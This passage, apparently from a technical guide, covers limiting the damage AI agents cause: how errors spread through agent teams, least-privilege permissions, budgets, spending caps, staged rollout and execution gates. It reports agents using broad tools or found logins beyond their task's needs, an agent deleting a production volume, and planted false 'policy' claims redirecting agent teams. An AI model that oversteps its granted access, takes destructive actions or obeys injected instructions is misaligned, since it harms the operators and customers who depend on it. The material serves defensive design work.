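The condition describes growth that continues round after round, which requires a route back to an earlier agent. But an error can reach all five agents in a chain without one, through just four successful handovers. With β = 0.92 and a single attempt at each handover, the chances of the error reaching each agent in turn are 100%, 92%, 85%, 78% and 72%, for an average of 85%. Agents that keep repeating the error get more attempts, which raises the average. The error would eventually fade, but with δ = 0.005 the first agent alone would need about 138 rounds to have an even chance of dropping it, and most jobs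 end long before that.

The condition can also overstate how far an error will spread. In one test with the agent framework AutoGen, a protective layer cut β from 0.26 to 0.05. The error was still above the threshold because the fitted δ was zero, yet it reached only 8% of agents instead of 76%. It was growing by about 15% a round, and the job ended before it could spread far. Xie and colleagues call the ratio βρ/δ a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk. For a short job, a designer learns more by running the full equation or by counting how many agents read a given message directly or indirectly.

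### Where the error enters, and how to stop it

Xie and colleagues also put a more realistic error, an outdated notice about a change of data source, in the first agent's instructions. It reached every agent in five of six popular agent frameworks and 89.2% of agents in the sixth. Some of the teams included an agent to review the work, but this did not reliably stop the error from spreading.

A false claim inserted as an ordinary message almost never reached the final result, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. When the researchers presented the claim as company policy or an approved instruction, it reached the final result in 85% to 100% of runs in most frameworks. They were simulating an attacker, but an outdated official document looks just as authoritative even when no one intends harm.

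In teams with a central agent, an error that started with that agent reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

To limit the spread, the researchers put a tracing layer between the agents. It works in four steps:

1. A program splits each message into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with a record of claims already confirmed, and of where they came from.
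3. It passes on claims that match the record and sends contradictory ones back to the agent for rewriting.
4. Depending on the setting, it checks unknown claims against outside evidence or passes them on marked as unverified.

The layer kept the planted error out of the final result in an average of 89% of runs at its fastest setting, and 93% and 94% at the two more thorough settings. The paper's summary gives the figure as at least 89%, but the worst single combination, at the fastest setting, reached only 58%. Asking agents to review their own messages kept the error out in an average of 32% of runs. A version that checked claims but did not block them did so in only 3%, which shows that blocking was essential.

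All these runs used planted attacks, and the researchers compiled the facts that the layer consulted. A company whose reference documents are outdated would get less protection. The result still supports placing a program between agents, where it can stop a claim before other agents build on it.

### What the 17.2 figure means

The best-known figures on errors in agent teams come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT. They compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, across six benchmarks and models from three companies. They report that independent agents, whose outputs a program merely joins together, amplify errors 17.2 times, while agents under a central coordinator amplify them 4.4 times.

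These are trace-level factors, which Kim and colleagues define as the extra computing work caused by failures between agents. They estimate it from the text the agents produce during a run. The task-level factor is the share of tasks the team fails divided by the share a single agent fails. They put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The last column below uses their average success rates, which give slightly lower values.

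| Arrangement | Trace-level factor | Tasks solved | Task-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate with each other | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Coordinator plus direct exchange | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The two factors differ so much because extra work often doesn't change whether the task succeeds. An agent can waste many steps on a misunderstanding and still finish correctly. The task-level factor also can't exceed 1.87, because a single agent already failed 53.4% of the tasks and a team can at most fail all of them.

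In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) cites an earlier version of the study, with 180 configurations, and describes 17.2 as the ratio of the two error rates. That would require single agents to fail less than 6% of the time. Kim and colleagues also write in places as if errors grew 17.2-fold, so the confusion is understandable. In their own statistical model, the trace-level factor did not significantly predict performance once they accounted for other properties of the team.

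A designer should use the task-level factor to estimate how often a team will produce a wrong result. If the shop replaced its refund agent, which makes ten ordinary mistakes a day, with a team, it would expect about 12 a day using the task-level factor of 1.18, but 172 using the trace-level factor of 17.2. The trace-level factor is better suited to comparing how much work different teams waste.

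Even the task-level average can't safely be applied to another job. On financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions, a coordinated team failed 0.57 times as often as a single agent. On a planning game whose steps depend on each other, a coordinated team failed 1.66 times as often as a single agent, and independent agents 1.92 times as often. The shop's 1% error rate is also far below the rates in the study, so it could grow by a much larger factor.

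In Banu's worked example, three agents each write part of a software change, which works only if all three parts are right. If each agent has a 10% chance of error, the change fails 27.1% of the time, 2.71 times the rate of one agent. If a central reviewer catches half of the errors, it fails 14.3% of the time, 1.43 times the rate of one agent. The calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent, which is doubtful when they run on the same model. A designer therefore has to measure the actual ratio by giving the same tasks to one agent and to the team.

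A coordinator can filter out workers' mistakes, as in Banu's example, but its own mistakes reach the whole team, as Xie and colleagues found. The team therefore most needs a check on the coordinator's messages, done by something other than the workers who act on them.

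## Limiting what the system may touch and how much it may change

Engineers can limit the damage an agent does without knowing which mistakes it will make. They can restrict which records, accounts and machines it has permission to change, and cap how many of them it can change before somebody has time to step in.

### Least privilege

Limits on what a system may touch follow the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975. Every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Much of the recent research on AI agents applies the principle against attackers, but the original passage, reproduced in Shostack + Friends' *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005), gives limiting damage from accidents and errors as the main reason for it. In *Design for Least Privilege*, Barrett,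 Joyner and colleagues at Google raise the same concern about people, asking how many of the commands that engineers type by hand in an emergency could cause serious damage through a single typo.

| Limit on reach | In the shop | What happens to a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower task | The agent decides refunds and nothing else | A misread message cannot change a price |
| Read-only access by default | The agent can read orders but can write only to the refund queue | A wrong edit to an order fails |
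| Tools with one operation | A tool that refunds an existing order, instead of the whole payments API | The agent cannot pay someone who never bought anything |
| Short-lived credentials for one project | A token that works only for refunds and expires after 15 minutes | A token left in a file is useless the next day |
| Separate test and production environments | The test agent has no login for the live database | An agent that confuses the two gets an error message |
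| Nested sandboxes | The agent's process sees one folder, reaches two network addresses and has a daily budget | A mistake that gets past one layer meets the next |

A token that worked only for web domains would have stopped PocketOS's agent from deleting the volume. The safety of read-only access depends on what the data contains, because an agent may find a login there and use it, as some did in Kaya and colleagues' experiments.

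*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes nested sandboxes that restrict, from the innermost outward, the process, the files, the network, the rate of API calls and the budget. It points out that OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI can offer a fully automatic mode because its sandbox limits the damage the agent can do. A tighter sandbox also reduces what the agent can do, so the designer has to find the tightest one in which the agent can still finish its task.

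### Working out what a task needs

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which least privilege can apply. For the refund agent, they are which tools it sees, whether the current step needs the tool it picked, which order and amount it enters, how much of the customer's record a tool returns, and how much authority a sub-agent receives.

Many systems limit only which tools an agent may use, which still allows a wide range of actions. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. A landlord raises the rent, and the agent has to change standing order 7 to 1,200. A permission that names only the tool would also let the agent change standing order 6, which pays for a Spotify subscription.

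Sharma and colleagues generated thousands of calls that AgentDojo's 97 tasks did not need and checked which ones various permission systems would allow. They weighted each call by its harm, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible payment. A list of the right tools for each task still allowed 35.5% of the weighted total, while a list that also fixed the exact arguments allowed 0.2%. The researchers took the exact list from the known solutions, so nobody could write it in advance. Five existing permission systems allowed between 8% and 30% of the weighted total in their standard settings.

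Permissions also fit better when they are set by task instead of by job title. *SkillScope* (2026) counts an action as unnecessary if the task would still come out right without it, so the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, compared the two approaches on office tasks from an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions. Fixed limits for each department removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted access that an agent with all 15 permissions would have. Adding a small model that read each task and predicted its permissions raised this to 84.4%. But 23% of the tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed, above the 10% limit Noyan had set beforehand for practical use.

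Some tasks have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, there were at least two minimal sets, each allowing operations that the other did not. The figure for Google was 3.2%. Official risk levels don't settle the choice, because Microsoft assigns the same level to a grant that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses a program can call) and one that reaches 11. The designer has to compare what a mistake could do under each set.

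### Why the agent should not choose between narrow and broad tools

A designer who gives an agent both narrow and broad tools may not be able to rely on it to prefer the narrow ones. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this in 544 simulated scenarios, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could complete the task. Six of the eleven models, in more than 30% of scenarios, used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones.

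Failures made the use of broad tools much more likely. The first call to each narrow tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to a broad tool after trying one narrow tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. In a real system, a brief network fault could therefore lead an agent to use far more authority than its task needs.

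In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with labels on the tools, such as "write, cost 3/10". They also tried a written instruction to use the least privilege and to retry narrow tools first. The table gives their results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model that improved most.

| What the model received | Used a broad tool too early | Used a broad tool at any point | Finished without a broad tool |
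|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of broad tools. The model tried all three narrow tools, got three temporary errors and then used a broad one, although every narrow tool would have worked on a second call. Even with both labels and the instruction, it used a broad tool in 39.3% of scenarios, though none required one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used broad tools, but without labels or the instruction it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually stopped and reported the errors.

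Training a model to use less authority can also help. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) did this with a small model and cut its use of excess authority by 6.99 percentage points. Both they and Parkinson and colleagues conclude that such methods complement enforced limits but can't replace them. The shop should therefore still remove the whole payments API from the refund agent's tools if the agent never needs it.

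### How a program checks a request

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a program that checks every request against the agent's limits. It runs outside the model, so nothing the model writes can change the limits. Suppose the refund agent asks to refund $200 on one order. The program makes six checks:

1. **Identity.** It confirms which agent sent the request and on whose behalf.
2. **Scope.** It confirms that this agent may issue refunds, on this order, using this class of data. It also looks for forbidden combinations with earlier actions, such as emailing an outside address after reading confidential records, and confirms that the agent has enough budget left.
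3. **Context.** It confirms that the request belongs to the current task and the current version of the rules, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
4. **Approval.** It scores the action for irreversibility, blast radius and sensitivity. Above a threshold, the action needs a single-use approval for exactly this refund.
5. **Evidence.** It confirms that the log is available. If it can't record the action, it refuses it.
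6. **Intent.** It compares the action with the task that the user declared at the start.

If any check fails, the program refuses the request. On an idle laptop processor, 99% of full checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds, so they need not noticeably slow an agent.

A mistaken refund can still pass all six checks when the agent is allowed to issue refunds, the order exists, and the amount is ordinary, so catching it requires rules about the refund itself. Likewise, in Muruaga's tests with planted attacks, 60.4% of one group of harmful actions got through because each was a single action that the agent was allowed to take.

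### Permissions that shrink with each handover

When an agent passes work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent should not be able to do more damage than the agent that gave it the work. Muruaga proves that this holds under certain rules. At each handover, the program computes the sub-agent's scope:

> sub-agent's scope = parent's scope ∩ what the sub-agent's role allows

The symbol ∩ means that the sub-agent keeps only what appears in both. Forbidden combinations carry over and can only accumulate.

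Each agent also has a damage budget. Every resource has a damage score between 0 and 1, and using it spends that much of the budget. An agent's blast radius is then:

> blast radius = resources in its scope with a damage score ≤ (budget ceiling − budget already spent)

The theorem states that, for every agent in a chain of handovers:

> sub-agent's blast radius ⊆ parent's blast radius

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the sub-agent's blast radius is also in its parent's. The proof has three steps:

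1. The sub-agent's scope is an intersection with its parent's, so it contains nothing that the parent's does not.
2. The sub-agent's ceiling is no higher than its parent's, and it inherits everything the parent has already spent. Its remaining budget is therefore no larger.
3. A resource in the sub-agent's blast radius is within the sub-agent's scope and remaining budget, so it is also within the parent's.

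The same argument applies at the next handover, and so on down the chain.

Muruaga's method for assigning damage scores is:

> damage score = 0.4 × breadth + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Breadth reflects how many people and systems the resource affects. All three factors range from 0 to 1, and an organisation can change the default weights.

| Resource | Breadth | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Damage score |
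|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user's calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Customer's personal record | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Email to an outside address | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Production database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 |

Suppose an agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and changes one calendar entry, which uses 0.14. It has 0.86 left, enough for an outside email but not for the production database. It then hands work to a sub-agent. By default, the ceiling falls to 70% at each handover, so the sub-agent's ceiling is 0.70. The 0.14 already used counts against that ceiling, leaving 0.56. The sub-agent can edit the shared document once, and after that it has only enough left for one calendar entry. It cannot access customer records.

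The theorem assumes that the operator assigns the scores during setup and that every agent in the chain uses the same ones, but it doesn't require the scores to be accurate. If someone had scored PocketOS's volume as a harmless test resource, the sub-agent's blast radius would still be no larger than its parent's, but both could include the production database. The guarantee's usefulness therefore depends on how well the operator knows what each resource contains.

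The theorem also compares each sub-agent with its parent individually, so it doesn't limit what a team can spend in total. If the agent in the example started ten sub-agents, each with 0.56 left, they could together spend 5.6, more than the 0.86 their parent had. The team's total is limited only if all its agents draw on one shared balance.

### Caps on size, speed and spending

The refund agent needs permission to pay refunds, so limits on what it can access can't stop it from paying wrong ones. A post on EngX, an engineering community site, recommends capping items per run, actions per minute or day, and spending, with the tightest caps on actions that are hard to reverse.

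A cap has to be based on what an action affects. PocketOS lost its database to a single command, so a limit of ten commands a minute would not have helped, but a limit on records deleted per command might have.

Assume that the misreading's 100 wrong refunds a day all concern sale items. If a program pays out at most $5,000 a day for such items, the largest possible loss over five days falls from $100,000 to:

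> 25 refunds × $200 × 5 days = $25,000

The cap applies to all refunds, so it delays valid ones as well as wrong ones. Suppose 20 customers a day have a valid claim on a sale item, for example because it arrived damaged. On an average day their refunds total $4,000, which is under the cap, so the shop pays all of them. During the misreading, the system approves 120 refunds a day, but the cap allows only 25. If they arrive in random order, the shop pays about 21 wrong refunds and 4 valid ones each day. Over five days it loses about $21,000, and about 79 customers with valid claims have to wait.

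With a cap of 25 refunds a day, some valid claims would wait even if the system misread nothing. If valid claims arrive at random and average 20 a day, they exceed 25 on about one day in nine. A higher cap would delay fewer valid claims but allow more wrong refunds.

A single cap on all refunds would protect less. If the shop approves half of its 1,000 daily claims at $200 each, it normally pays $100,000 a day. The misreading adds $20,000, so a cap set 25% above normal would not take effect. Caps work best on categories small enough for an error to stand out.

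The shop also has to decide what happens to the refunds it holds back. If the program moves them to the next day, wrong refunds keep going out after someone switches the agent off, until the queue is empty. If they wait for a clerk, the clerk can also spot the error from the length of the queue, which would hold about 95 refunds on the first evening of the misreading and few or none on an ordinary day. A clerk who noticed that evening would keep the loss to $5,000.

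### Staged rollout and automatic stops

Changes such as a new model, a new prompt or a reworded policy introduce many errors. As AWS observes on its architecture blog, releasing new software to production always carries some risk, so teams should limit how many customers a bad release affects. In a staged rollout, the new version first handles a small share of the work, and the share grows only if nothing goes wrong.

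Suppose the misreading comes from a new prompt, and the shop first uses that prompt for 5% of claims. That is 50 claims a day, and the misreading affects about five of them. Over five days, the error costs $5,000 instead of $100,000. A clerk could also check all 50 by hand, find the problem on the first day and keep the loss to $1,000.

A small trial finds common errors but misses rare ones. An error that affects one claim in a thousand would appear in this trial about once every 20 days. The trial also has to include the kinds of cases where the error occurs, since a trial without sale items would not reveal this misreading. Staged rollout does not help with errors that arise when the shop has changed nothing, such as when customers start making a new kind of claim.

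An automatic stop covers some of those cases. EngX recommends a "safe mode" in which the agent keeps summarising and drafting but can't send or change anything, and people take over those actions. The organisation should practise using this mode and decide in advance who can trigger it. A program can also trigger it, which removes "days to stop" from the damage formula.

The trigger for stopping the agent should be set higher than the cap. If the shop stopped the agent every time approvals for sale items exceeded 25 in a day, it would do so about 40 times a year for no reason. Under the same assumption of random arrivals, valid claims would almost never reach 40 in a day. The misreading produces 120 a day and would reach 40 in about eight hours. By then the cap would have let through at most 25 refunds, so the loss could not exceed $5,000 even if nobody was watching. Real claims vary more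 than this assumption implies, for instance after a holiday, so the shop should set the trigger from its own records.

### Dividing customers into cells

Another way to limit the effect of one error is to run several separate copies of a service, called cells, each serving some of the customers. The design resembles the bulkheads that divide a ship's hull, and AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) recommends it for cloud services.

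A talk at Conf42 (2021), a conference for engineers, uses an example with eight servers and eight customers. If every customer uses every server, one customer's faulty requests can bring down the service for everyone. If the servers form four cells of two, with two customers in each, the same fault affects only 25% of customers. Each cell needs spare capacity, however, because losing one server halves its capacity.

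Shuffle sharding gets more out of the same servers by giving customers overlapping pairs. The number of different pairs among eight servers is:

> (8 × 7) / 2 = 28

Suppose the service has 28 customers, each with a different pair, and one customer's requests crash both of its servers.

| Servers shared with the faulty customer | Number of customers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 (the faulty customer) | No service |
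| One | 12 | One server left |
| None | 15 | No effect |

With four ordinary cells, seven of the 28 customers would lose service, but with shuffle sharding only one would, provided that the other customers' software tries the second server when the first doesn't answer and that this server can carry the load. According to AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*, the technique grew out of Route 53, Amazon's service for translating web names into network addresses. Larger systems separate customers further. In an example from Grafana's *Configure shuffle sharding*, each customer uses 4 of 50 partitions, which gives about 230,000 combinations and a 71% chance that two random customers share no partition.

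AWS warns that cells lose much of their benefit if they depend on each other. For AI agents, shared credentials are one such dependency. If each cell's agent can log in only to its own cell, a wrong delete command destroys only that cell's customer records, whereas the command could reach every cell if all the agents shared one administrator's login.

Cells also don't protect against a mistake that every copy makes. If the shop ran its refund agent in four cells with the same model and policy, all four would misread the same clause. The shop could still release a new prompt in one cell first, which makes cells a convenient unit for staged rollout.

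### An incident-triage agent at Amazon

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent in daily use that investigates alarms for the team that runs the servers behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. The agent runs on Kiro, the tool involved in the Cost Explorer interruption, but it has only read access to AWS accounts.

When an alarm opens a ticket, a program starts a separate agent session for it. The agent searches logs and other records, rules out possible causes and posts a diagnosis on the ticket, with links to the queries behind each claim. An engineer then decides what to do. One alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and the agent posted its diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. The engineer only had to read it and reply with a sentence.

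Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, and Somarouthu writes that the rest can be gated. Triage therefore needs very little write access, but the percentage doesn't measure the remaining risk, because all the direct changes come from the other 3.1%. Reads can also do harm indirectly if a wrong diagnosis misleads the engineer.

The team also limits how much the agents can do. Ten agents may investigate the same incident at once, but a shared record ensures that together they file only one ticket with the team responsible. In another case, the service's isolated cells helped the agent trace 96.5% of the errors to just two cells, after an alarm had seemed to show that a whole model was running out of capacity.

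The agent's memory is harder to contain. The system stores engineers' corrections and adds them to every later session, so a wrong one could affect all future investigations. Somarouthu reports that the program capturing these corrections once accepted whatever text was pending. Engineers do review the playbooks the agent drafts for new kinds of incident.

### What narrow access costs

Triage is unusually well suited to narrow access because it is mostly reading. Agents that book travel or manage accounts have to change things, so critics can reasonably object that strict limits would make them useless. In several measurements from 2026, the limits prevented agents from completing between none and about half of the tasks they could otherwise complete.

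Sharma and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 97 tasks with and without each of five permission systems, and included no attacks. For the results in the table, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 wrote the rules or judged the calls in each system.

| Permission system | How it decides | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Unneeded access allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Writes rules for each task and updates them as results arrive | 87.6% | 87.6% | 10.3% |
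| Claude Code's Auto mode | Judges each call | 92.4% | 89.0% | 30.1% |
| Permission Assistant | Predicts whether the user would permit each call | 85.6% | 74.2% | 8.1% |
| CaMeL | Tracks where data comes from and where it may go | 86.6% | 64.9% | 9.0% |
| AC4A | Writes one set of permissions at the start | 85.6% | 50.5% | 11.1% |

The number of tasks lost to access limits depends more on whether the rules fit the task than on how tight they are. The tightest systems did not lose the most tasks. Progent and AC4A allowed almost the same amount of unneeded access, but the agent completed 37 percentage points more tasks under Progent. When the smaller model Haiku 4.5 wrote the rules, the drop in task completion grew from 35 to 46 percentage points under AC4A and from zero to five under Progent.

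One wrong refusal can end a whole task, so the risk of failure grows with each call, as it does with errors in a chain of steps. If a permission system allows each needed call 98% of the time, a task that needs ten calls will have all of them allowed only about 82% of the time.

Muruaga's checks lowered task success by 13.9 percentage points when the program blocked every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve such actions. These figures come from 949 combinations of an AgentDojo task and a planted attack, so they don't isolate the effect of the checks in ordinary use. With simulated approvals, success fell by 10 points on banking tasks but did not fall on travel tasks.

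All these results come from simulated tasks, and none measures how much accidental damage the limits prevented. They do show that narrow access can have little downside when the limits fit the work. They also support the recommendation in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* to measure wrong refusals and the burden on users alongside prevented attacks.

An organisation can measure wrong refusals before it enforces any limits. Noyan's design and Muruaga's check of the declared task both have a mode that logs violations without blocking them. After a few weeks, the log shows which ordinary tasks the limits would have stopped, and the organisation can add the missing permissions. The limits provide no protection during the trial, so it should run in a test environment or on a small share of the work.

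## Separating the proposal of an action from its execution

A permission system can check whether the refund agent may issue refunds, but not whether a particular refund makes sense. A further safeguard is to have the agent only propose refunds, in a fixed format, and leave payment to an execution gate written in ordinary code. The gate compares each proposal with the shop's records and with fixed rules, then pays or refuses. Only the gate holds the login for the payment service, so the agent cannot pay a refund that the gate has refused.

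### One refund, from proposal to log

Suppose a customer wants money back for a coat, and the agent sends the gate this proposal:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Proposal number | 7731 |
| Action | Refund |
| Order | 48213 |
| Amount | $200 |
| Reason | Arrived damaged |

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, use a similar format for changes to cloud servers, with an action, a target, parameters and a justification. The shop's gate could process the refund in six steps:

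1. It checks the format, and refuses if a field is missing or the action is not on its list.
2. It looks up order 48213 in the shop's database.
3. It applies the rules: the order exists and belongs to this customer, it has no earlier refund, and the amount is no more than the customer paid.
4. It marks the order "refund in progress", in the same database operation that confirms the rules still hold.
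5. It sends the payment with the proposal number attached, using a credential that expires soon afterwards.
6. It logs the proposal, the facts it found, the result of each rule and the bank's reply.

The gate itself looks up the order because the agent may be wrong about that too. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) applies the same principle to customer-service agents. Its gate accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims.

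If the gate refuses an action, it tells the agent why, and the wording matters. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 1,839 refusals in situations where no retry was safe.

| Content of the refusal | Share of refusals after which the model tried again |
|---|---|
| The record has changed, with a possibly outdated copy of it | 48.2% |
| The record has changed, with the current version of it | 26.6% |
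| A condition failed, with the current version of the record | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and the value the gate found | 1.6% |

The gate would block those retries too, but some agents never find another way to complete the task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes a booking task that an agent failed in all five attempts because it kept running into refusals. A gate therefore needs a limit on retries, after which a person takes over.

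If the order database times out, the gate can reject the proposal, since it hasn't paid anything yet. A timeout from the bank is harder to handle than a refusal, because the money may or may not have left and a second payment could refund the customer twice. The gate should leave the order marked "in progress" and check with the bank whether proposal 7731 was paid. It can also resend the payment under the same number, if the bank treats repeated numbers as one payment. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) includes such numbers, known as idempotency tokens, in its design for an "execution gateway".

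The proposal number doesn't prevent the gate from repeating a refund that a clerk has already made by phone, because that refund has no proposal number. Zheng and colleagues tested a gate with this flaw, and it allowed duplicates of actions that someone else had taken. The gate also has to check whether the refund has already been made.

### When the facts change before the payment

An agent reads the state of the world in one step and acts on it in a later one, and that state may change in between. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes this gap in language-model agents by its established name, "time of check to time of use". Much of the delay comes from the model. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that an agent operating a web browser can take seconds or longer to choose its next action, while the page keeps changing.

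A gate that rechecks the facts just before acting makes the gap much shorter but doesn't close it. Zheng and colleagues tested this on a PostgreSQL database with 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. When they forced a change into the gap between the gate's check and its write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe. A gate that put the check inside the write operation allowed no unsafe writes in either case, as long as its conditions covered the hazard. This is why the shop's gate marks the order in the same operation that checks it.

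The designer also has to decide which changes should stop an action. A version check blocks the action if the record has changed in any way since the agent read it, so a courier's tracking update would block a refund. A condition check tests only the facts the refund depends on. Across 1,600 harmless changes, the version check blocked the action 80% of the time and the condition check never did.

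However, the condition check missed all five hazards that the researchers had deliberately left out of its conditions, such as an approval that had expired in the meantime. The version check stopped three of the five, because those three changed the same record. It can catch some changes that nobody anticipated, but it also refuses many actions unnecessarily. Those refusals are probably too frequent for routine refunds but reasonable for deleting a database.

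A version check also needs a version number from a reliable source. When the gate used the number from the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models gave the wrong number. The rate was zero when the system recorded the number itself.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers separated proposals from execution long before language models existed. Crenshaw (2008) traces the Simplex architecture to Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, and describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. The machine normally runs under a complex controller that nobody can fully verify. A decision module examines that controller's commands, and a simple, verified controller takes over when the machine nears the edge of its safe region.

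In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) introduces the idea with a sorting example. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a small program checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. This works because checking that a list is sorted is easier than sorting it.

A steering command may have no such check, because a computer often can't tell whether the command is correct. The computer can still predict whether the aircraft would stay in a state that the simple controller can handle. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and allow all others.

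*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states R as those from which the simple controller can keep the system within its safety limits indefinitely. If x′ is the predicted state after the next command, the switching condition is:

> if x′ is in R, run the complex controller's command; otherwise, switch to the simple controller

For example, a train travels at 20 metres per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared and has to stop before a barrier 225 metres away. The simple controller only brakes, and from this speed it needs 20² / (2 × 1) = 200 metres to stop. The decision module runs once a second.

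| Command for the next second | Distance left afterwards | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the speed | 205 m | 200 m | Allow |
| Accelerate by 0.5 m/s² | 204.75 m | 210.1 m | Brake now |

The calculation needs a known safe state, here a train standing still before the barrier. Without one, the simple controller has no target and there is no way to work out R. The controller also needs enough time to reach that state. If the module waited until the train was 190 metres from the barrier, nothing would have gone wrong yet, but the train could no longer stop in time.

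The simple controller can be very basic. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which uses a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre to keep fighter jets from flying into the ground. The Boeing 777 has a more capable secondary controller, based on the older 747's control laws, and its modern controller is supposed to stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds a waiting time before switching back to the complex controller, so that the system settles first.

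A gate that controls refunds can fall back on doing nothing, because an unpaid refund is a safe state. But if an agent is halfway through moving a database or adjusting a cooling system, stopping may cause damage, so the gate needs another fallback, such as a tested program that restores the previous settings. *GURU* (2026), a design for engineering and operations, uses validated solvers and collision-avoidance algorithms for this purpose.

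Simplex's guarantees also depend on a model of how the machine moves, and no comparable model exists for the meaning of a customer's complaint. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) acknowledges this limit for AI-proposed changes to cloud systems. Its gate can enforce the procedure for admitting a change, but confidence that the change makes sense is only probabilistic.

### Which errors a rule can catch

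Suppose the shop's policy excludes sale items unless they arrived damaged. The gate would catch some of the agent's errors and miss others:

| Error in the proposal | Does the gate catch it? |
|---|---|
| The order does not exist | Yes, when it looks up the order |
| The amount is $2,000 for a $200 coat | Yes, the amount exceeds the price paid |
| The shop has already refunded the order | Yes, the earlier refund is on record |
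| The coat was a sale item, and the agent gives the reason as "changed mind" | Only if someone has written a rule for sale items |
| The customer bought two coats at the same price, and the agent picks the wrong order | No, both orders pass every rule |
| The customer dislikes the colour, and the agent reads this as damage | No, "arrived damaged" is a valid reason |

A rule for sale items would have prevented the $100,000 misreading, as long as the agent reported the customers' reasons correctly. The rule fails in the last row because it depends on a fact that comes only from the agent's reading.

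A gate catches only errors that someone can state in advance, as conditions on facts that the gate can obtain. This limit is hard to escape because, as *Planning for Mistakes* points out, directly detecting a wrong prediction is usually difficult, since otherwise the system might not need the prediction at all. For example, the shop wouldn't need the agent if rules could decide every refund correctly.

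The designer can still extend what the gate covers by finding independent evidence. If couriers record damaged parcels, for example, the gate can compare the agent's stated reason with the courier's report.

### Parallax and Sovereign Agentic Loops

Two systems from 2026 build complete agents around a gate. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) presents one for personal computers. Its language model runs in a process that cannot open files or run commands, and a second process holds the tools. Every proposal passes through up to four tiers of checks: fixed rules, then pattern matching combined with a trained classifier, then a separate language model, then a person. An error in any tier blocks the action, as does a person's failure to answer within five minutes. The system also saves a copy of a file before changing or deleting it.

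In He and Yu's Sovereign Agentic Loops, a system for managing cloud servers, the model sees placeholder names instead of real ones and sends each proposed action to a gate with a justification. The gate first applies fixed policies to the real state of the system, then compares the justification with measurements. For example, it rejects a proposal to shut down a server for "high CPU utilization" if the server's CPU utilization is 15%. An approved action gets a short-lived credential, and a tamper-evident log records each decision. If any step fails, the gate blocks the action.

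| | Parallax | Sovereign Agentic Loops |
|---|---|---|
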